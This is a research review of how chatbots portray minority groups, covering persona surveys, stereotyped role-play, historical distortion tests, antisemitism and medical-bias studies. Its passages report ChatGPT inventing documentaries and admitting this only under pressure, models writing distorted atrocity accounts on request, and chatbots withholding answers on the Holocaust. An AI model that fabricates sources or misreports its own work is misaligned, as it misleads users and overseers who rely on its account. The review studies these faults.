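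Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested directly whether a model's answers depend on the group. He used Pew surveys and 169 groups defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The model was Mistral-7B, a small one from 2023. The test changed the whole identity in the prompt and measured how much closer the model's answers came to the new group's real answers:

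1. The model answers as a member of group A, and the researcher measures how far its answers are from those of group B.
2. The model answers the same question as a member of group B, and the researcher measures the distance again.
3. The difference between the two distances is the benefit of naming the right group.

Replacing the identity reduced the model's error by an average of about 0.004, which is less than 2 percent of its total error of about 0.37. Telling the model which group it was speaking for therefore hardly improved its accuracy. The answers may have changed more than this average suggests, because harmful changes would cancel out helpful ones.

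The percentage makes the model look even less responsive to identity than it was, because much of its error had nothing to do with group differences. For groups defined by age and party, the model's error was 0.300, while averaging the real answers of the other groups gave an error of 0.133. The model was often wrong about how Americans in general would answer, and changing the identity could not fix that. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, and changing the identity moved the model's answer by 1.7 points, or about 15 percent of the real gap. This comparison is easier to interpret than the percentage, but it covers only one question.

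The original Mistral-7B was not trained to follow instructions. In a version that was, the new identity moved the answers by 3.9 percent of the error, so the lack of this training doesn't explain the result. Newer and larger models might respond more strongly, as Sonnet did in Chen and colleagues' test.

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports a fault like Model C's, a wrong level for everyone. Four models answered a depression questionnaire 28,800 times as people from different groups. Their scores were higher than those in a national health survey for every group the researchers could check, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on a scale that goes up to 24. Comparing the groups only with each other could have missed this error.

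### Members of a group who all sound alike

Models can also understate the differences within a group, and they can do this while exaggerating the differences between groups, because a model that gives every Velian the same opinion makes Velians look both uniform and unlike everyone else.

*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) was an early test that used software to measure how similar GPT-3.5's texts about each group were. In July 2023, the model wrote 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, such as stories and biographies, about American men and women from four racial groups. Two stories about Black men, for example, were nearly identical and both began "In a world divided by prejudice". Compared with texts about white Americans, texts about African Americans were more alike by 0.33 standard deviations, those about Asian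 Americans by 0.31 and those about Hispanic Americans by 0.18. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations.

Lee and colleagues found unequal variety, but their result doesn't show how much variety would be accurate because they did not collect texts by or about real people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with real people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, which covered 3,200 participants and 16 identities. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 answered as members of the same groups.

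The models' answers varied less than those of real group members. For some groups, the answers also resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own words. When the question was what life is like for someone with a given identity, this happened in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. One model, asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, began by saying that it could not "visually observe the nuances" of the border. The researchers suggest this is because texts that name a group are often written by outsiders, while members seldom state their identity when they write about other things.

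Later tests found similar patterns. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that Middle Eastern and Hispanic characters varied less than those of other ethnic groups. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a comparison of 141 real people with more than 1,500 characters played by models including GPT-4o. A model playing a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Real people might mention one or two of these subjects, but they talked more about their work, children, volunteering and health.

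### Speaking as a member and answering about the group

If a chatbot writes that 60 percent of Velians want state-run railways, it has made a claim about the group, and one survey can contradict it. If it speaks as a Velian and says she wants state-run railways, it has made no false claim, since some Velians do want them. Researchers can judge answers of this second kind only by looking at many of them together.

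Role-play still provides some evidence about direct answers, because both probably draw on the same associations with a group's name. Wang, Shan and Ku tested whether models rely on these associations by giving them one person's earlier answers with another person's profile. Among real people, those with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own shares or similar investments outside a retirement account than those who earned $30,000 to $50,000. The gap in the models' answers was 51 points when grouped by the income stated in the profile, but only 2 points when grouped by the actual income of the person who gave the earlier answers, so the models were mostly describing what they associated with the stated income.

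But a model may contain more accurate information about a group than its role-played answers show. Robbani found that Mistral-7B's internal arrangement of groups partly matched their real differences in opinion, although this had little effect on its answers. A simple program that read the model's internal activity came 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. Asking for a percentage directly can also help. In Plečko and colleagues' test of American statistics, models scored higher this way than when the researchers derived the percentage from yes-or-no questions.

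The role-play results are therefore a good reason to distrust a chatbot's unsourced claims about what a religious or ethnic group thinks, but they don't show how often such claims are false. Researchers could find out by asking chatbots, with and without web search, what share of Catholics and of atheists gave each answer in the Pew survey. The answers would show whether a chatbot that reverses the two groups in role-play also reverses them when asked directly.

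## How accurate are answers about the history, health and identity of minority groups?

Researchers have found many faults in what chatbots write about the history, health and identity of minorities, but few have measured how often the answers are false. Some tests score whether a model rejects a prejudiced statement, and others score whether an answer plays down an atrocity or would offend the people it describes. In the clearest factual errors, chatbots repeated outdated beliefs about race in medicine and invented sources about Indigenous Australians.

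### Atrocities played down

Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, tested how models describe 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, including genocides, colonial rule and the suppression of minorities. For each event they wrote two short accounts, one following mainstream scholarship and the other a distortion promoted by a government or political movement. For the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, for example, the scholarly account describes a waste tank explosion that spread radiation across the Urals, while the distorted one describes a small industrial accident.

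A language model turned each event into 11 neutral requests, such as a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five medium-sized models answered all 5,500 requests, and three judge models decided whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account. The researchers then repeated the test with requests for the distorted version, such as a post defending a country against "false accusations". The table gives the share of answers that most of the judges did not place closer to the scholarly account:

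| Model | Neutral request | Request for the distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The last column measures how readily a model follows instructions more than how accurate it is, as do the malicious prompts in NewsGuard's tests. The neutral column isn't an error rate either, because the judges found that few of the failed answers presented the distortion as the truth. Those that did made up 0.8 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's failed answers and 4.2 percent of Mistral's, or roughly 0.1 and 1.3 percent of all their answers. More than half of GPT-4.1-mini's failed answers mentioned the event but left out or softened the worst facts. Calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" would be one example. Another 16 percent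 of its failed answers stated the core facts and had only minor faults.

Grok-3-mini's most distinctive fault was false balance. In 45 percent of its failed answers, it presented the two accounts as equally valid or gave arguments for both without indicating which was correct. This can be a factual error, because it may imply that historians are divided when they are not, whereas softened wording is more often an omission.

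Some of the failures probably come from the type of request. Social media posts, museum labels, commemorative speeches and debate arguments had the highest failure rates, while fact checks and textbook chapters had some of the lowest. A 280-character post has to leave out most of what happened, and a debate calls for both sides. But for one museum label, the model invented a dam burst that killed hundreds of people, when the request had described the Kyshtym disaster only as a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957.

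The country results are weak because most of the 45 countries and regions had few events. Iran had the highest rate, but it had only one event, and 38 of the countries and regions had about 79 events in total. Germany and Russia, with about 75 events each, had rates of 11 and 12 percent. The researchers suggest that models do better on events that are extensively documented and internationally agreed upon, such as the Holocaust.

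No historians helped to write the accounts or judge the answers, and most of the sources were Western or in English. Five people checked 30 answers, and the judge models' majority verdict matched theirs 86 percent of the time. But the judge models ranked the tested models differently on how well they resisted requests for the distorted version. GPT-5-nano's ratings gave GPT-4.1-mini a failure rate of 72 percent and Qwen3 a rate of 95 percent, while Gemma's gave them 90 and 80 percent.

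### Labelling statements as true or false

*In Generative AI We Trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether chatbots can judge truth, by asking ChatGPT and Bing Chat to label 25 statements as true, false or borderline. There were five statements each on the Holocaust, LGBTQ+ debates, COVID-19, climate change and Russia's war in Ukraine. The researchers asked in three languages and sometimes attributed a statement to American or Russian officials or social media users, making 375 prompts for each chatbot.

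| Language | ChatGPT correct | Bing Chat correct |
|---|---|---|
| English | 79% | 66% |
| Russian | 70% | 70% |
| Ukrainian | 68% | 66% |

The rate of wrong labels showed no statistically significant difference between subjects, but the chatbots were more likely to give no answer about the Holocaust or Ukraine. The researchers suspect that developers had restricted answers on sensitive subjects. Not answering keeps a chatbot from endorsing Holocaust denial, but it leaves someone who has just read a denier's claim without a correction.

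Both chatbots are long obsolete. With only five statements per subject, the test could have missed even a fairly large difference between subjects. It also graded only the labels, so a chatbot could get credit for correctly calling a statement about the Holocaust false even if its explanation was wrong.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

*Generating Hate*, published in March 2025 by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how far models agreed with 86 statements about Jews, Israel, the Holocaust and various conspiracy theories. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3-8B, according to Fox Business' *ADL issues 'urgent call' alleging anti-Israel bias*. Each model rated every statement 100 times. "Strongly agree" usually scored 1 point and "strongly disagree" 4, so a higher average meant less bias.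 ADL left refusals out of the averages.

Llama had the worst average overall. On statements about the Holocaust, many of which tested factual knowledge, it averaged 3.3, while most of the models averaged 3.8 or 3.9. That doesn't reveal how often Llama accepted a falsehood, as two invented models show. Each rates the same false statement 100 times:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree (4 points) | 30 | 77 |
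| Somewhat disagree (3 points) | 70 | 0 |
| Strongly agree (1 point) | 0 | 23 |
| Average score | 3.30 | 3.31 |
| Accepts the false statement | 0% | 23% |

Model A and Model B have nearly the same average, but Model A always rejects the falsehood, though often too mildly, while Model B accepts it almost a quarter of the time.

Other statements were hard to check, such as the generalization "Jews in business go out of their way to hire other Jews". The instructions added to the problem by asking for "the most likely answer", which a model could take as a request to predict what most people would say. ADL acknowledges that its scale may conflate factual inaccuracy with prejudice, but its press release, *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025), presented the results as evidence of "misinformation" as well as bias.

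One comparison in the study does bear on accuracy. All four models rejected the statement that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. When the statement blamed "the Jews" instead, every model except GPT-4o scored worse. Both statements are false and almost identically worded, so the answer format can't easily explain the difference. Refusals might explain it, because Llama declined 26 percent of all prompts and ADL averaged only the remaining answers.

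Meta objected that ADL had tested an older model and that people usually ask open questions, according to Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate ‘concerning’ bias against Israel and Jews* (2025). Meta also told Fox Business that its updated chatbot answered the same prompts differently when it didn't have to choose from a list. Google also objected to the question format and said that ADL had used the developer version of Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply.

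The objection to the format is reasonable, because a single letter leaves no room to explain why a statement is false. But Meta's retest shows only that the format changes the answers. Someone would have to check the claims in the open answers to establish whether they were accurate.

In December 2025, three US senators described Llama as the most anti-Jewish of the major models ADL tested and asked which measures Meta uses to track antisemitic content (Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich, 2025, *Letter to Meta*). ADL tested a small open version of Llama, so its score is weak evidence about the Meta AI chatbot.

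### English and Persian answers

ADL's later study, *Lost in Translation* (2026), used open questions. In March 2026, ADL tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran. It asked each model each question ten times in English and ten times in Persian. ADL reports 800 answers, although that design would produce 640.

Every model's Persian answers were shorter and vaguer than its English ones. ChatGPT included nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in its Persian ones. ADL separates two kinds of difference, one of which is a gap in knowledge, and this is more useful than a single bias score. For example, Gemini was asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, which had begun on 28 February. In English it named the war and mentioned American casualties, but in Persian it described American involvement as something that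 might happen in future.

The other gap is in interpretation. Asked in English whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini called the word antisemitic, but in Persian, where the equivalent is a common derogatory adjective, it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. Failing to object to an insult isn't a false claim, though an answer that objected would inform readers better.

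Some answers neither fully reject nor endorse a false claim. Asked whether Donald Trump was acting as a "puppet for the Jews", Grok said in English that no credible evidence supported the idea. One of its Persian answers said that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", which implies that the accusation is partly true.

ADL published examples rather than error rates. Gemini translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker reviewed a sample of 20. ADL says it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism and had native Persian speakers review the findings. A different framework might change how "Jewlike" is judged, but it would not affect factual points such as the date the war began.

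### Invented sources about Indigenous Australians

Australian teachers must include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures in their lessons, and many feel unprepared to. Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for help with this, and describe the results in *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*.

Several of the answers were false by any standard. For a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed documentaries that do not exist. When the researchers questioned the list, it suggested ways to find them, and it acknowledged that they were made up only after the researchers persisted. The researchers also asked for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony that only an elder can deliver. ChatGPT produced guidance for an Acknowledgement of Country, which other people can give, but kept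 calling it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference correctly, then added made-up phrases in an Indigenous language.

Other complaints concern teaching or respect. One lesson plan told pupils to write as an Indigenous person during the war and to "emphasise empathy", which the researchers feared would lead to racist portrayals. A physics lesson compared Indigenous perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", as if Indigenous knowledge could not be scientific. Of the two, only the physics lesson implies a factual claim, which a critic can dispute with evidence.

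La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*, which summarises the underlying study in the *British Journal of Sociology of Education*, adds that the tools often separate Indigenous knowledge from its authors and custodians. The researchers also checked the answers against two guides for choosing teaching materials, both developed by or with Indigenous authors, and found that the answers consistently failed on attribution. The researchers give no count of false claims. A teacher could have caught the invented documentaries by looking up each title, but would need someone who knows the language to recognise invented phrases.

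### Debunked beliefs about race in medicine

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) found that four commercial models repeated medical beliefs about Black patients that doctors had rejected. The researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians reviewed every answer, and a third settled disagreements.

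All four models wrongly said that Black and white people's skin differs in thickness, but correctly said that white people do not have larger brains on average. GPT-4 answered correctly about pain in every run, while some of Claude's answers claimed a biological difference between Black and white patients. Models also invented equations for kidney function and lung capacity.

When asked how to calculate lung capacity for a Black man or woman, the models adjusted for race, and GPT-4 gave normal values 10 to 15 percent lower than for white people. The answers did not mention race when the question left it out. For kidney function, some answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a race-based formula whether or not the question mentioned race, and some justified it with false claims about Black people's muscle mass.

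Some of these answers were outdated rather than invented. Doctors had long used race in the standard estimate of kidney function. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* describes how Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, adopted a formula without race, which the country's main kidney organisations later recommended too. The change put one in three of the group's Black patients into a different category. In their 2023 study, Omiye and colleagues cite the National Kidney Foundation's 2021 announcement on removing race from the calculation and a 2023 official statement on lung tests. A model trained mainly on older textbooks would have learned the old rules. Search results that include current guidelines could correct those answers, and might also correct the claim about skin, a misconception among medical trainees.

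A later study, *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, put the same nine questions to Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2's answers about genetics, lung capacity and brain size contained no inappropriate race-based content, but some of the earlier faults appeared in other answers. These models are now old too. Newer papers such as *Same child, different risk* still cite the 2023 results as evidence of bias in leading models, but those results don't show how current models answer the questions.

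### Answers about LGBTQIA+ patients

In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (2025), Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues report a test they first described in 2024. Medical students and specialists in LGBTQIA+ health wrote 38 prompts, some one-line questions and others invented patient notes with a question. Many came in pairs that differed mainly in whether they mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, such as "Do lesbian women need Pap smears?" and "Do women need Pap smears?"

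Medically trained reviewers judged answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of GPT-4 for Stanford's medical staff. Depending on the model, they rated 43 to 62 percent of the answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned a minority identity, and 47 to 65 percent when it did not.

Mentioning an identity therefore did not make an inappropriate answer more likely, but the comparison uses few prompts. The list has 21 prompts with an identity and 17 without, so one answer changes a rate by 5 or 6 percentage points. The rates are consistent with 9 to 13 inappropriate answers in the first group and 8 to 11 in the second. Four of the prompts about LGBTQIA+ patients also had no counterpart, which makes the comparison less exact.

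The rates include more than factual errors. Inaccuracy tended to be the most common fault, but an answer could also fail for safety, privacy or bias, and Chang and colleagues counted "unwarranted vagueness" and misleading framing as inaccuracy. Their examples do include serious mistakes. One model advised a transgender man who was considering testosterone to freeze his sperm. Another suggested that a man with a runny nose might have *Chlamydia pneumoniae* because he has sex with men, although that infection spreads through droplets in the air. It did not suggest this when the prompt left out his sex life.

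These examples show why someone looking only at the overall rates could miss a problem for a particular group. An answer can count as inappropriate because it omits a screening option or because it gives a transgender man advice that makes no sense for his body. The reviewers found more severe bias in answers about LGBTQIA+ patients, even though the rates were similar.

A newer study, *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), covers mental health but does not test accuracy. Its researchers asked 50 questions in three versions, three times each. The user was described as straight in one version and LGBTQIA+ in another, and the third stated no identity. In one case the model added assumptions about how gay men cope, prompted only by the user being gay. The researchers counted this as discriminatory treatment. Checking accuracy would mean asking whether the assumptions are true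 of gay men in general, and then whether they apply to this user.

### Supportive answers about trans people

Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025), in *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, asked ChatGPT and Llama questions about trans people taken from Quora. Most of the 825 questions were hostile to trans people, but most of the answers were supportive, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you*. About 12 percent of the answers were openly transphobic. In one of those, the model claimed to be a 60-year-old Black woman.

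The models handled simple questions well, such as how to use "they" as a pronoun, but struggled to describe medical matters accurately. Many supportive answers also contained outdated or contentious content, according to Northeastern University. A checker can compare an old description of a treatment with current guidance, but contentious statements need a different test because informed people may disagree about them. Neither the 12 percent figure nor the share of supportive answers is an error rate, and both describe models from late 2023.

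Michael Ann DeVito, one of the researchers, criticises chatbots for presenting every complex question as having several sides. She says that the science on gender-affirming care is settled and points to very high satisfaction with the procedures. Studies of patients can measure satisfaction, and a chatbot that misreports those studies is wrong. But "gender-affirming care" covers several treatments for patients of different ages. In 2024 England's National Health Service stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers to children with gender dysphoria, while the American Academy of Pediatrics continued to support access to them. A chatbot that reports this disagreement is accurate, whichever side has the better evidence.

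Some projects ask trans people which faults matter before anyone grades an answer. *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (Ungless, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used surveys and focus groups with trans and nonbinary people to build the Transing Transformers Toolkit, which is mainly a classification of harmful responses but also suggests ways to evaluate models. A tester could use it to find subjects that outsiders would overlook, but would still need a reference source to decide whether a claim is false.

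Group members also notice faults that no reference source covers. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary and transgender participants described ChatGPT's writing about non-binary people as condescending and stereotypical, and felt that it dwelt on marginalisation instead of individuality. A story about one non-binary person's hardships contains no false claim about the group, but people who read only such stories may form a false picture of it.

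### Scoring accuracy separately from balance

In 2025, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues asked the free versions of eight chatbots about 30 topics in 15 countries, including caste in India, Indigenous land rights in Canada and LGBTQ+ rights in Egypt (*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, 2026). Local or subject experts wrote or verified a short description of each topic. Other experts used these descriptions as a guide while giving the chatbots separate scores from 1 to 5 for factuality, neutrality, balance and tone.

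Average factuality ranged from about 3.8 in Mexico, Romania and Colombia to 4.4 in Brazil and Egypt. The chatbots described in detail how Egyptian police and courts persecute LGBTQ+ people, which human rights organisations have documented for decades. They were vaguer about West Papua, a region of Indonesia. They often mentioned "long-standing tensions" there without conveying how many allegations of abuse the security forces face.

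Balance scores were lower than factuality scores in some countries, and the lowest average balance score was 3.4, in Peru. The chatbots described the work of Peru's truth commission on the internal armed conflict but sometimes neglected current disputes over how to teach and commemorate that history.

The experts' factuality scores combined accuracy with precision, so a vague answer could lose points without containing an error, and a score of 4 doesn't mean that 80 percent of the claims were true. Small differences between countries also mean little. The published averages are consistent with just 16 scores per country, one for each chatbot on each of two topics. If so, Egypt's average of 4.38 and Canad​a's 4.25 reflect a difference of only two points in total. Experts on one country may also have been stricter than experts on another.

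Different criteria can reverse a ranking. Grok had the highest average across all four scores (4.59) and Meta AI the lowest (3.63). But in January 2026, ADL's AI Index ranked Grok last of six models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The two tests probably covered different versions of Grok, but the results need not conflict, because a chatbot can describe Egyptian elections well and still fail to challenge an antisemitic premise.

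### Who should judge contested answers?

The choice of judge should depend on the claim. Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about the Velians:

| Sentence | Suitable judge | If the judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The army deported 30,000 Velians in 1923 | Historians who know the archives | Accept any figure in the range that historians support |
| Velians bury their dead at dawn | Velians from several places | Check whether the answer mentions that customs vary |
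| Velians need a lower dose of a common drug | Current medical guidelines | Check whether the answer says whose guideline it follows |
| The country owes Velians an apology | Nobody, because this is an opinion | Leave it out of the error rate |

Official bodies are the obvious source for medical standards, but a government can be the least reliable source on its own history. Many of the distortions that Ortu and colleagues collected came from states. Medical standards also change, as the kidney formula did, so testers need to record which version they used. *The indispensability of race in medicine* describes a continuing dispute among scholars over whether medicine should use racial categories at all, but testers don't need to settle it to mark an outdated formula wrong.

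Specialists' training can affect which answers they prefer. When the Med-PaLM researchers compared answers from Med-PaLM and the newer Med-PaLM 2 to Omiye and colleagues' questions, health equity experts tended to prefer Med-PaLM 2, while physicians tended to prefer Med-PaLM. If the researchers had used only one panel, they would have named one model as better without knowing that the result depended on who was rating. The panels compared whole answers, so their preferences don't show which panel was better at spotting false claims.

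Group members may recognise a coded insult or an obsolete term that others miss. In the Quora study, trans members of the team noticed transphobic content that their supportive colleagues overlooked. Scheuerman and colleagues therefore want people with personal knowledge of the community to judge such answers. But the trans members didn't always agree with each other, and knowing a community doesn't make someone an expert on a drug's side effects. Their judgement is most useful for assessing how an answer portrays trans people, and less useful for checking clinical statistics.

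Communities also decide who may pass on some Indigenous knowledge. The *Responsible use principles* of Monash University in Australia tell staff and students not to use AI tools, for now, when engaging with Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander knowledges, cultures or data, because such knowledge comes with relationships, responsibilities and rules that the community controls. A chatbot could describe a restricted ceremony correctly and still break those rules. Testers should record that as a breach of protocol rather than a factual error, and ask the community before publishing the answer as an example.

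Averaging all reviewers' verdicts can hide informative disagreements between groups. Suppose five Velians and five doctors review an answer about Velian health, and only the Velians flag it, all five of them. The overall rate is 50 percent, the same as if three Velians and two doctors had flagged it. If testers publish each group's verdicts separately and ask reviewers to identify the sentence at fault, readers can see whether the doctors missed a slur, the Velians rejected a correct statistic, or the two groups were judging different sentences.
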